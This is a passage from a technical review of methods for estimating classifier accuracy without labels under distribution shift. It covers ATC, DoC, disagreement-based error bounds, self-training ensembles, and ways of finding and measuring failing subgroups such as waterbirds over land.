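3. Multiply these shares by the numbers of predictions to estimate how many ill and healthy patients the model labelled correctly and incorrectly.
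4. Calculate recall, specificity or any similar measure from these counts.

Suppose the model labels 200 of 1,000 patients "ill" and the method estimates that 75% of these predictions are right, so the model found 150 ill patients. If the method also estimates that 95% of the 800 "healthy" predictions are right, the model missed 40 ill patients, and the estimated recall is 150 out of 190, or 79%. But if only 90% of the "healthy" predictions are actually right, the model missed 80 ill patients and recall is 65%. The same error in the estimate changes overall accuracy only from 91% to 87%.

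The table shows mean absolute errors on the new collections, in percentage points. The plain versions of ATC and DoC use the original formulas but replace accuracy with the measure of interest.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| ATC, plain | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| ATC, separate predictions | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| DoC, plain | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
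| DoC, separate predictions | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 |

Separating the predictions roughly halved the error in the accuracy estimates. Recall remained much harder to estimate, and even the best method was off by 10.5 points on average. With DoC, separating the predictions improved the accuracy estimates but worsened the recall estimates. An estimator can therefore come within 4 points of the overall accuracy while its estimate for the patients who matter most is off by almost 19 points.

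On new images from the collection that supplied the training data, the two versions of ATC misestimated accuracy by at most 0.4 points and recall by at most 4 points. These good results on held-out source data did not predict the larger errors elsewhere.

### A planted artefact

Flühmann and colleagues also created a spurious correlation whose strength they could control. They added two vertical white bars to some of the X-rays and trained a network to detect fluid around the lung. In the training and validation data, 80% of the images showed either an ill patient with bars or a healthy patient without them. The other 20% were minority images, in which this pairing was reversed. The researchers then built 50 test sets of 1,000 images for each minority share they tested, from 0 to 100%.

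This design avoids the main weakness of the one-class sets in ODP-Bench. Flühmann and colleagues kept the proportions of ill and healthy patients the same in every test set, so even a set of only minority images contained both classes. Any error on that set comes from the misleading artefact, not from a change in class proportions.

As the minority share grew, the model's accuracy fell, and the estimates fell by less. They were too high when minority images were more common than in the source data and too low when minority images were rarer. The model was less confident on minority images, as Flühmann and colleagues had intended, but the drop in confidence did not match the drop in accuracy. The two versions of ATC did best overall.

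A short calculation explains why the errors change sign. If each group keeps the same images and only the groups' shares change, true accuracy is a linear function of the minority share $s$. ATC's estimate is linear too, because it is the share of images above a fixed threshold, and so is DoC's, because it is an average. The tester fits both estimators on source data with $s = 0.2$, so there the estimate equals the true accuracy. If the estimate is $G$ points too high on a pure minority set, then in a mixture it is off by

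$$\frac{s - 0.2}{0.8}\,G.$$

For example, if $G$ is 20 points, the estimate is 5 points too low when no images come from the minority, correct when 20% do, and 7.5 points too high when half do.

The experiment used a weaker correlation than Waterbirds does, and white bars may be easier or harder for a network to learn than a natural background. Still, because the images and the task stay the same, the experiment gives more direct evidence than the PACS comparison that a spurious correlation makes estimates too high on a minority group.

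### Changing the share of ill patients

In a second experiment, Flühmann and colleagues left out the artefact and varied only the share of ill patients, from 5% to 95%. None of the methods was reliable across this range. The ATC and DoC estimates were close to the truth at 38%, the share in the full dataset, but became less accurate as the share moved away from that in either direction. Average confidence was accurate only where the model happened to be well calibrated.

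The worst-group sets in ODP-Bench lie beyond the end of this range, because all of their images belong to one class. Part of the failure on those sets could come from the class shares alone. Five estimators still ranked models well on the PACS subsets, which also contain only one class. This is consistent with the X-ray results, because the models' order stays the same if a change in class shares makes all their estimates too high by a similar amount.

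No version of the estimators estimated every measure well. The plain versions of ATC and DoC did well on measures such as recall and specificity, which stay constant when only the share of ill patients changes. The versions with separate predictions did better on precision, the share of "ill" predictions that are right, which depends on the share of ill patients. A tester has to know which kind of shift has occurred to choose between them. Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining these estimators with methods that detect and identify shifts.

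### A later test on rare classes

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test in which the target sets contain only the two rarest classes. It compares DoC with versions that correct the confidence separately for each class, and with an ensemble called MOVAL. These are the mean absolute errors in five of its settings, in percentage points, with the model's highest class probability as the confidence score in the first two columns:

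| Setting | DoC | DoC, separate for each class | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 35.5 | 29.3 |

Using a separate correction for each class reduced the error in all five settings and removed most of it in the fourth. This suggests that some of the error on rare classes comes from applying the same correction to every class. In the fifth setting, however, even the ensemble was off by 29 points.

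The improvement may not carry over to groups that break a spurious correlation. A per-class correction can compensate for a model that predicts "waterbird" too rarely, but it treats a waterbird on a land background that the model labels "landbird" the same as a real landbird with the same confidence.

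## Bounding the error with a second model trained to disagree

For someone deciding whether to deploy a model, overestimating its accuracy is usually worse than underestimating it by the same amount. Confidence-based estimators mostly overestimate accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested several of them on 11 image datasets. ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, and average confidence did so in 88%. The overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell.

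Training a second model to disagree with the first gives an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. This limit can show that a model meets an error requirement, but not that it fails one. If a rule allows 20% error and the limit is 15%, the model passes. If the limit is 60%, the true error could be anything from 0 to 60%, so the tester needs another way to determine whether the model passes.

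### The critic and the bound

The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to give the same answers as the model on source data and different answers on target data. Independently trained models disagree only where their training happened to lead them apart, whereas the critic disagrees on purpose. The disagreement discrepancy between the model $h$ and another classifier $h'$ is

$$\Delta(h,h') = \epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h'),$$

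where $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ are the shares of target and source examples on which the two predict different classes.

Now treat the true labels as a classifier too, and call it $y^*$. The model's disagreement with $y^*$ is simply its error, so

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*).$$

The tester can measure the source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ but not $\Delta(h,y^*)$, which depends on the target labels. The critic takes the place of $y^*$. If its discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, then with probability $1-\delta$

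$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

where the hats mark values measured on $n_S$ held-out source and $n_T$ held-out target examples. The last term allows for chance variation. At $\delta = 1\%$ it is 10.7 points with 1,000 examples of each kind and 3.4 points with 10,000.

In a two-class task, the tester labels each source picture with the model's own prediction and each target picture with the opposite class. The critic is a linear classifier fitted to these labels, using numbers the model has already computed for each picture. Suppose the model's source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source pictures and 12% of target pictures. The limit on the model's target error is then 5 + (12 − 2) = 15%, or 18.4% once the term for 10,000 examples is added.

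### No more adversarial than the critic

The bound depends on the assumption that $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$, which means that the model's error rises from source to target data by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic is trained to disagree with the model on target data, whereas nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular model fail. They also cite evidence that simple classifiers built on a network's internal features can do well on shifted data, so the available critics may include one close to the true labels.

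Every label-free method needs some assumption, and this one is easy to state. But a tester can't check it without target labels because, apart from chance variation, it holds exactly when the bound does. Rosenfeld and Garg, who had the labels, tested it on shifts with at least 500 target examples. They confirmed it with near certainty in 56% of cases for critics that used all of the model's features, and in 26% for critics that used only its logits. The other cases were inconclusive.

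The formula also assumes that one labelling rule fits both settings. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) gives a more general version, which adds the familiar term $\lambda$ that nobody can estimate without target labels.

### How often the bound held

The table excludes models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which are a special case. An accuracy figure "held" if it was no higher than the true accuracy. Errors are in percentage points.

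| Method | Mean absolute error | Held | Average overestimate when it did not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

The shifts included satellite images from later years, tissue slides from new hospitals, corrupted photographs and unseen subpopulations. The critic on logits gave useful bounds even where accuracy dropped by as much as 70 points. They were about 15 points too pessimistic on average, but small samples account for some of that. A few target sets had as few as 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone is more than 18 points.

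A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract a safety margin from an ordinary estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this by fitting the margin on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out. With a margin meant to hold 95% of the time, ATC had the same average error as the critic, and its bound held in 94.4% of cases. When the bound failed, though, it was 8.8 points too high on average.

The exception is domain-adversarial training, which uses unlabelled target data to make a network's features similar in both settings. A critic can agree with the network in one setting and disagree in the other only if it can distinguish the two, so this training keeps the discrepancy small even when the network is inaccurate. For these models, the bound computed from the logits held only 75% of the time.

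### What happens on a minority group

Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the source data and all of the target data. The model gets 40% of the group wrong and everything else right, so its source error is 2%. A critic that can recognise the group will disagree with the model on every example in it and agree with it everywhere else, which means disagreeing on 100% of the target and 5% of the source. The discrepancy is 95%, so the bound on the target error is 2% + 95% = 97% before adding the sampling term.

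The limit is valid, because the true error is 40%, but it is useless. A model that got the whole group right would have a source error of 0 and a limit of 95%, so the tester could hardly tell the two models apart. This follows from how the best possible critic behaves. As the analysis by Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, implies, it flips the prediction on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the frequencies of inputs in the two settings, the largest discrepancy is therefore

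$$\max_{h'} \Delta(h,h') = \sum_x \max\big(0,\ p_T(x) - p_S(x)\big).$$

The model $h$ does not appear on the right-hand side. With an unrestricted critic, the limit is the source error plus a measure of how far the inputs have shifted.

Mixed target data give a smaller upper limit on overall error, but not much more information about the group. The last column of the table below divides the overall limit by the group's share of the target data, a share the tester would have to know.

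| Group's share of target | True overall error | Limit on overall error | Limit on the group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| 10% | 4% | 7% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 47% | 94% |
| 100% | 40% | 97% | 97% |

In this example, the tester can get a better estimate than the bound by using the critic to find the group among the labeled source pictures. The critic disagrees with the model on exactly the source pictures that belong to the group. About 200 of 4,000 held-out source pictures would belong to it, enough to measure the model's 40% error on the group to within 7 points. This works only if the group looks the same in both settings and the critic can pick it out.

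### Restricting the critic

A critic given less information finds a smaller discrepancy, which lowers the bound on the error. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore prefer critics that take only the logits as input. They reason that a trained network's features contain little information that isn't already in its outputs, and on their datasets the tighter bound nearly always held.

This restriction could make the bound too low on a minority group. Suppose half of the source pictures show waterbirds, and the target contains only waterbirds over land, which again make up 5% of the source. The model labels 40% of them "landbird", with the same logits as real landbirds, and the other 60% "waterbird", with the same logits as waterbirds over water. A critic that takes only logits as input can't distinguish this group from the others. The most it can do is flip every "waterbird" prediction, and these make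 up 60% of the target and 48% of the source. The discrepancy is then 12% and the bound is 14% plus the sampling term, while the true error is 40%. This critic misses confident mistakes for the same reason that ATC does.

So the limit for the same group can be 97% or 14%, depending on what the critic is given, and the true error is not close to either. Real networks will fall between these extremes, but it is hard to know where without labels.

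Rosenfeld and Garg looked for a sign that a bound might be invalid. As they gave critics fewer of the main directions of variation in the features, the bounds eventually became invalid on a large share of shifts. Around the same point, the critics also became slower to learn to agree with the model on source data. To score this, they divided the highest agreement a critic reached by the sum of all the rises and falls in agreement on the way there, so a steady rise scores 1. The score was roughly related to the margin by which a bound held, but they describe it as the first measure they tried.

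Mishra and Liu instead restrict the critic with a domain classifier trained to tell source from target examples. They give less weight to the critic's disagreement on target examples that look like source examples. This reduced the average error from 15.3 points to 11.9, but the limit held in 93.4% of cases instead of 98.9%.

The method assumes that where source and target overlap, the model's mistakes make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. A minority group can break this assumption because it occurs in both settings and its mistakes can become more common, rising from 2% of the source to 40% of the target in the example above. A good domain classifier would detect that the group is 20 times as common in the target and would hardly discount it, which leaves the limit at 97%. A poor classifier might treat the group as ordinary source data. The critic's training would then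 push it only weakly to disagree, and the limit could fall towards the source error of 2%.

None of the three papers on this bound tests it on a worst group. The closest experiment, by Mishra and Liu, used CivilComments, and its target was all comments with the identity label "black", half of them toxic. A toxicity classifier was right on about 75% of the source comments and 65% of the target comments. The original method gave a lower bound of 58% on target accuracy, and Mishra and Liu's version gave 63%. Both bounds held and were usefully tight, but neither applies to the toxic or the harmless comments alone.

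### A flaw in how critics learn

A count of disagreements gives the optimiser no gradient to follow, so training minimises a smooth loss function instead. Marchant and colleagues proved that the usual losses are inconsistent when there are more than two classes, meaning that minimising them may not give the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data and a completely flexible critic. The error bound can then be too low.

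The size of the problem depends on the number of classes $K$. The best critic flips a prediction whenever an input is more common in the target than in the source. With the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg use, the critic flips it only once the input is $(2K-2)/K$ times as common, which is 1.8 times for ten classes. If a group grew from 10% of the source to 17% of the target, this critic would not flip the group's predictions and would miss 7 points of discrepancy. A loss from earlier work on detecting harmful shifts has an even higher threshold of $K-1$, or 9 times for ten classes.

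Their replacement loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic assigns to the model's predicted class. It penalises agreement without pushing the critic towards any particular alternative. The new loss produced the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of shifts and models tested. It also beat both earlier losses every time when the researchers altered half of the target images to fool the method.

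The bounds became more reliable, but for small values of $\delta$ they still failed more often than they should with either loss. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they left out domain-adversarial models from that check, and the 130 combinations include them.

The correction changes nothing for Waterbirds and CelebA, because all three losses are equivalent with two classes. With more than two classes, a better critic finds more disagreement, which raises the limit. The correction can therefore fix a limit that was too low, but it can't tighten one that is already 97%.

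### Self-training ensembles

A related method uses disagreement to find individual mistakes as well as to estimate accuracy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, compare the model with a group of check models that try to be right, not contrary:

1. Train several check models, typically five, on the labelled source data.
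2. Flag every target example on which their majority vote differs from the model's prediction.
3. Train the check models further on the source data plus the flagged examples, with the majority vote as the label and a small weight.
4. Repeat, typically for five rounds. The share of examples without a flag is the estimated accuracy.

The result is an estimate, not a bound. It is accurate if the check models are right where the model is right, keep disagreeing with it on the flagged examples, and are either right or divided on the mistakes not yet flagged. The table shows results for a version that also aligns the check models' features between source and target. Errors are in percentage points. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are real mistakes with the share of mistakes that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

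| Target data | Error, average confidence | Error, self-training ensemble | F1 score of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten and printed digits | 40.4 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 35.3 | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.77 |
| Wildlife cameras | 38.8 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 29.0 | 1.8 | 0.43 |

On the wildlife pictures, where the mix of species changes, the estimates were even better with check models that differed only in their random starting weights. The error was 1.5 points.

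On Amazon, where the task is to tell positive from negative reviews, the accuracy estimate was the best in the table, but the flags had an F1 score of only 0.43. If the number of flags is about right, that score means that more than half of them are false alarms and more than half of the real mistakes have no flag. The false alarms and missed mistakes cancel in the total, as they do for ATC.

None of the 59 tasks in the study isolates a worst group, so the method's performance on one can only be inferred from the procedure. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy is overestimated when the check models repeat the model's mistakes. They therefore use diverse check models, which helps when there are many classes because the check models can be wrong in different ways. With two classes, a check model that disagrees with a mistake must be right, so the majority vote flags a misclassified waterbird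 over land only if most of the check models recognise it.

If all the check models rely on the background, no pictures are flagged and the estimated accuracy is close to 100%. If most of them recognise even some of the waterbirds over land, the later rounds could help, because the flagged pictures are added to the training data with the label "waterbird". The source data lack such pictures, and a few hundred of them might make the check models rely less on the background.

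## Finding the failing group when nobody has named it

A tester often has a pile of target pictures and no list of groups. Before estimating accuracy on waterbirds over land, this tester has to notice that the background matters at all. The search has three steps:

1. Infer a hidden attribute for each picture, or cluster the pictures so that similar ones end up together.
2. Combine the attribute or cluster with the class to form candidate groups.
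3. Estimate the model's accuracy in each candidate group.

The second step and any direct measurement in the third need class labels. Testers have labels only for the source data, so most methods search for groups there and do not establish whether the same groups matter in the target data.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods search for subsets of the data, called slices, that have something recognisable in common and on which the model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, start by using CLIP to turn each labelled picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers. They then fit a mixture model, which assigns picture $i$ to cluster $S_j$ with a probability proportional to

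$$P(S_j)\;P(z_i \mid S_j)\;P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the list of numbers, $y_i$ the true class and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the content of the pictures counts. A larger $\gamma$ favors clusters whose members also share a true class and a prediction, such as waterbirds that the model labels "landbird". Finally, the method compares each cluster's average with a long list of phrases and picks the closest one as a description.

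Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a model and at least one slice on which the model was known to fail. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. The score behind these figures is lenient because it counts only how many of the ten examples that belong most strongly to a cluster are in the true slice. A method could get a perfect score on a slice of 1,000 pictures and miss 990 of them, so a high score doesn't guarantee that accuracy on the cluster would match accuracy on the slice.

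For slices caused by a spurious correlation, the much cruder method of sorting examples by true class and predicted class did better than Domino's mixture model. This works because a model that relies on the background makes many of its mistakes on images where the background is misleading. It works less well for the rarest group, waterbirds over land. Given the accuracies of Kumar's network and the training proportions, about 80% of the misclassified landbirds would be over water, but only 26% of the misclassified waterbirds would be over land. The network rarely fails on waterbirds over water, but there are so many of them that they still account for most of the misclassified waterbirds.

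Later methods improve on Domino but need class labels too. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports better scores on a public set of 886 of these test cases. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that predict human-readable concepts before predicting a class, and clusters the misclassified validation examples by the concepts the network got wrong.

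Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted Domino for target data by dropping the true class from the formula. They fitted 15 clusters on validation images and assigned test images to them without labels. To check the method, they added two artefacts to chest X-rays and treated one, a hospital tag, as unknown. Grouping the images by cluster revealed the large accuracy gap that the tag caused, while grouping them by the known artefact did not. However, at least one cluster matched neither artefact.

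On X-rays without added artefacts, the method consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. Sorting the same images by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group that bad. This is good evidence that clustering can expose failures nobody thought to look for. Although the method forms groups without labels, Bissoto and colleagues used the true labels to calculate all of these accuracies. A tester with unlabelled X-rays would have 15 groups and no accuracy for any of them.

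### Group inference from training behaviour

Group inference methods look at how a network learns instead of what the pictures contain. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed a two-layer network at the start of training. They proved that the push an attribute $s$ gives the output towards class $c$ grows in proportion to

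$$\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,t,$$

where $n_{c,s}$ is the number of training examples of class $c$ with the attribute, $n_{c',s}$ the number in the other class, $n$ the total, $\lVert v_s\rVert$ the strength of the attribute's signal and $t$ the number of training steps. In Waterbirds, nearly all the training pictures over land show landbirds, so a land background quickly pushes the output towards "landbird". Water pushes it the other way. Waterbirds over land and waterbirds over water therefore get different outputs within the first few passes through the data, even though they have the same label.

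Their method, SPARE, stops at that point and clusters the outputs within each class, which requires class labels. The smaller clusters should contain the minority groups. Yang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet pictures with nine broad classes and no known spurious correlation. Inspecting the clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects and mistook many frogs for insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had recovered 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 78.8% to 85.4% for three earlier methods. But on the standard benchmarks, they chose the stopping point using validation data with group labels, which a tester in this situation doesn't have.

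Another approach uses the network's mistakes. The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* splits each class into an "easy" branch, for training examples the network gets right, and a "hard" branch for those it gets wrong. It then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class, so that it can also sort new pictures. Class labels are needed for training but not for sorting. If the background matches the bird in a share $\rho$ of the pictures, and the network follows the background with probability $1-\epsilon$, the minority's share of the mistakes is

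$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, this is 72%. Few networks depend that much on the background. On new pictures in the training proportions, minority-group pictures would make up about 45% of the mistakes Kumar's network makes.

The hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men, but only 47% of harmless skin lesions without a colored patch, the misleading artefact in that dataset. They can also take in many majority examples. The easy landbird branch kept 92.3% of landbirds on land. If that rate held in the training set, the other 7.7% would be about 270 pictures, more than the roughly 150 landbirds on water in the hard branch.

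Unlabelled target pictures can also help with the search. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier for the hidden attribute by comparing the training data with a second dataset, which can be unlabelled, where the groups have different shares. They train the classifier's output to correlate with the class label in the training data but to have a different relation to the class in the second dataset. This rewards the classifier for detecting the background rather than the bird, because only the background's link with the class changes. Their method found over 60% of the minority examples on all four datasets they tried, and over 80% on three.

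### The perturbation test

SPARE has to examine the network at the right point in training, while Kumar proposes a test for a network that has finished training. By then the network fits nearly all of its training pictures, so its mistakes no longer reveal the groups. Kumar's idea is that the network classifies majority pictures by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", but has to memorize the exceptions one by one, and that memorized answers should change more easily when the picture is altered. The test blurs each training picture enough to remove fine detail while keeping colors and coarse shapes, and flags the picture if the predicted class changes.

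| Group | Training pictures | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 256 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 130 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 39 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 37 |

The test flagged 70.4% of the minority pictures (its recall), but only 36.6% of the flagged pictures were from a minority group (its precision). Flagging a picture requires no labels. Kumar then uses the class labels to divide the flagged pictures into waterbirds and landbirds. This makes waterbirds on land easier to find, because they make up only 8% of all 462 flagged pictures but 51% of the flagged waterbirds (39 of 76).

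Kumar retrained the network so that the flagged and unflagged pictures of each class counted equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% reached using the true groups. This is a strong result for such a simple test, but it comes from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur.

The test may not work on target pictures, because the network hasn't memorised them. If the network labels a new waterbird "landbird" because of the forest behind it, the blurred picture still shows a forest, so the prediction will probably stay the same. The test would then miss the pictures the network gets wrong. In ODP-Bench, neighborhood invariance, which relies on a similar idea, failed to rank models correctly on waterbirds over land.

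### The predicted-label trap

Suppose the tester has inferred the backgrounds and has 1,000 target pictures of birds on land. To form groups, the tester also needs a class for each picture. The true class is unknown, so the tester might use the model's prediction instead, even though it may be wrong.

Say that 100 of the birds are waterbirds, of which the model finds 60, and that it also mislabels 18 of the 900 landbirds as waterbirds. Even if someone then told the tester exactly which predictions were right, the choice of groups would change the result:

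| Grouped by | Group | Pictures | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | Waterbirds | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| True class | Landbirds | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Predicted class | "Waterbird" | 78 | 60 | 77% |
| Predicted class | "Landbird" | 922 | 882 | 96% |

Worst-group accuracy is 60% when the pictures are grouped by true class but 77% when they are grouped by predicted class. Grouping by predicted class puts the 40 waterbirds that the model misclassified in the "landbird" group, where they are too few among 922 pictures to lower the group's accuracy much.

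Grouping by true class measures recall, whereas grouping by predicted class measures precision. Since precision depends on how common each class is, the worst figure by predicted class can change a lot while the model stays the same. Here the model always finds 60% of waterbirds and mislabels 2% of landbirds:

| Share of waterbirds | Worst accuracy by true class | Worst accuracy by predicted class |
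|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 38% |
| 10% | 60% | 77% |
| 25% | 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% | 71% |

So the error doesn't have a consistent direction. If a model labelled every bird on land "landbird", grouping those birds by predicted class would produce only one group. If 10% of them were waterbirds, the group's accuracy would be 90%, and nothing would show that the model had misclassified every waterbird.

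The same substitution can also occur less visibly within a method. The most striking result in Bissoto and colleagues' study is a group of skin lesions, 721 harmless and 17 malignant, on which the model was only 5% accurate. To score that low, the model must have labelled at least 680 of the harmless lesions "malignant". The clustering weighted the model's predictions heavily and apparently gathered a large set of false alarms. Finding them is useful, but the 5% is close to a precision figure and does not show whether the model found all, some or none of the 17 cancers.

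*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses predicted groups to decide how many times to split the data. As a proxy for worst-group accuracy, it uses the lowest validation accuracy among the branches to which the network assigns the pictures. Each branch includes a predicted class, so a waterbird that the network mistakes for a landbird is placed in a landbird branch. The proxy followed true worst-group accuracy closely on the paper's benchmarks, but the table above shows how much the two can differ when class shares change.

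### When discovery fails

Methods based on early training assume that the network learns the spurious attribute first. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, using two versions of a dataset where the task is to recognise four kinds of place. In training, 98.5% of the pictures of each kind contain a matching type of object, such as sports equipment in recreational places. The equipment is always a golf ball in the easy version but can also be a basketball or a tennis ball in the hard version, where the network takes longer to learn the link between object and place.

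In the hard version, group inference methods wrongly assigned many more minority pictures to the majority. The network was already using some features of the place itself early in training, so its outputs no longer separated the groups cleanly. This table shows worst-group accuracy after retraining with the inferred groups:

| Source of the groups | Attribute learned early | Attribute learned later |
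|---|---|---|
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| JTT (mistakes of a partly trained model) | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| EIIL (split on which the attribute's link with the class differs most) | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| True groups, balanced | 64.4% | 69.9% |

With an attribute learned early, inferred groups were about as useful as true ones. With the attribute learned later, SPARE fell almost 8 points behind the results with true groups, JTT fell 14 points behind, and EIIL fell 4 points behind. A tester can't tell from unlabelled pictures which case applies, since the attribute is unknown.

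More groups also make the problem harder. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison of training methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over methods, was at most 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight, and 18 with sixteen. The datasets differ in other ways, and some methods used the true groups, so the difficulty of finding groups doesn't fully explain the trend. But a tester who overlooks one of sixteen groups could easily miss the one with the lowest accuracy.

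A group can also be too small to form its own cluster. Bissoto and colleagues divided about 22,000 test X-rays into 15 clusters, averaging roughly 1,500 images each. If 50 images came from a failing group, they could go unnoticed in a cluster with high accuracy. More clusters would produce more small ones, many of them accidental. Konforti and colleagues point out that some slices reflect noise rather than a systematic failure, and their ranking gives very small slices less weight. This is sensible for someone with limited time to inspect slices, but it ranks the rarest groups lower.

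### The lowest of many estimates

Suppose the tester has formed the candidate groups and labelled some pictures in each. The obvious next step is to report the lowest accuracy, but that figure will on average be too low. Each measured accuracy differs from the true one by chance, and the minimum tends to pick out a group that had bad luck. In symbols, if $Y_k$ is the measured accuracy of group $k$ and $\mu_k$ its true accuracy,

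$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k Y_k\big] \le \min_k \mu_k,$$

because the minimum can never exceed the measured accuracy of the group that is truly worst, which is right on average.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, study this problem for summaries of how unequally a model treats different groups of people. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. A calculation for groups like these gives the following averages for the lowest measured accuracy:

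| Number of groups | 50 labels per group | 500 labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 74% | 78% |
| 15 | 70% | 77% |
| 100 | 65% | 75% |

With 50 labels in each of 15 clusters, the lowest-scoring cluster would on average appear 10 points worse than the rest even if the model were equally accurate on all of them. Sampling error probably also explains part of the 18-point gap that Joshi and colleagues found with 16 groups of about 250 test pictures each. If every group had a true accuracy of 75%, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 5 points below the average.

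Measures of spread have the same problem. Lum and colleagues show that the variance of the measured accuracies is, on average, the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance. In the simulation with 100 identical groups, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance. Uncertainty intervals are usually computed by resampling the data many times and recalculating the variance, which adds more noise. In that simulation, none of 1,000 such 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero, even after the first correction. With a further correction for the resampling noise, 99.7% did.

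A simpler way to correct the estimate of the lowest accuracy is to split the labelled data, using one half to choose the group that looks worst and the other half to measure it. Bad luck in the first half doesn't affect the second, so among the 100 identical groups the second measurement would average 80%. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen group, but that group may not be the worst one. If two groups have true accuracies of 70% and 72%, and the tester uses 50 labels from each to choose between them, the choice will be wrong about 41% of the time. Over all choices, right and wrong, the second measurement will average 70.8%, slightly above the true minimum.

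Splitting the data helps only if the rule for grouping pictures doesn't depend on whether the model was right. Konforti and colleagues cluster only misclassified examples, so the accuracy in each of their slices is zero by construction. The crude method that beat Domino on spurious correlations has a similar limitation, because one of its groups is waterbirds that the model labelled "landbird", on which accuracy is zero in any dataset. To measure accuracy meaningfully, the tester has to define the group by something visible in the picture, such as a land background, and include the waterbirds there that the model got right.

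Without any labels, the tester would have to estimate each group's accuracy and take the lowest estimate. Chance matters less here because unlabelled pictures are plentiful, but the estimators' errors differ from group to group. Models can be confidently wrong on a minority group, so that group's estimated accuracy may be among the highest, and the lowest estimate would then belong to another group.

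### From a candidate group to its accuracy

A candidate group usually contains some pictures from other groups, and they distort its accuracy. If half of the candidate group belongs to the minority, and the model is right on 60% of those pictures and 98% of the others, the measured accuracy is 79%. The tester would have to know what share of the candidate group belongs to the minority to correct for this.

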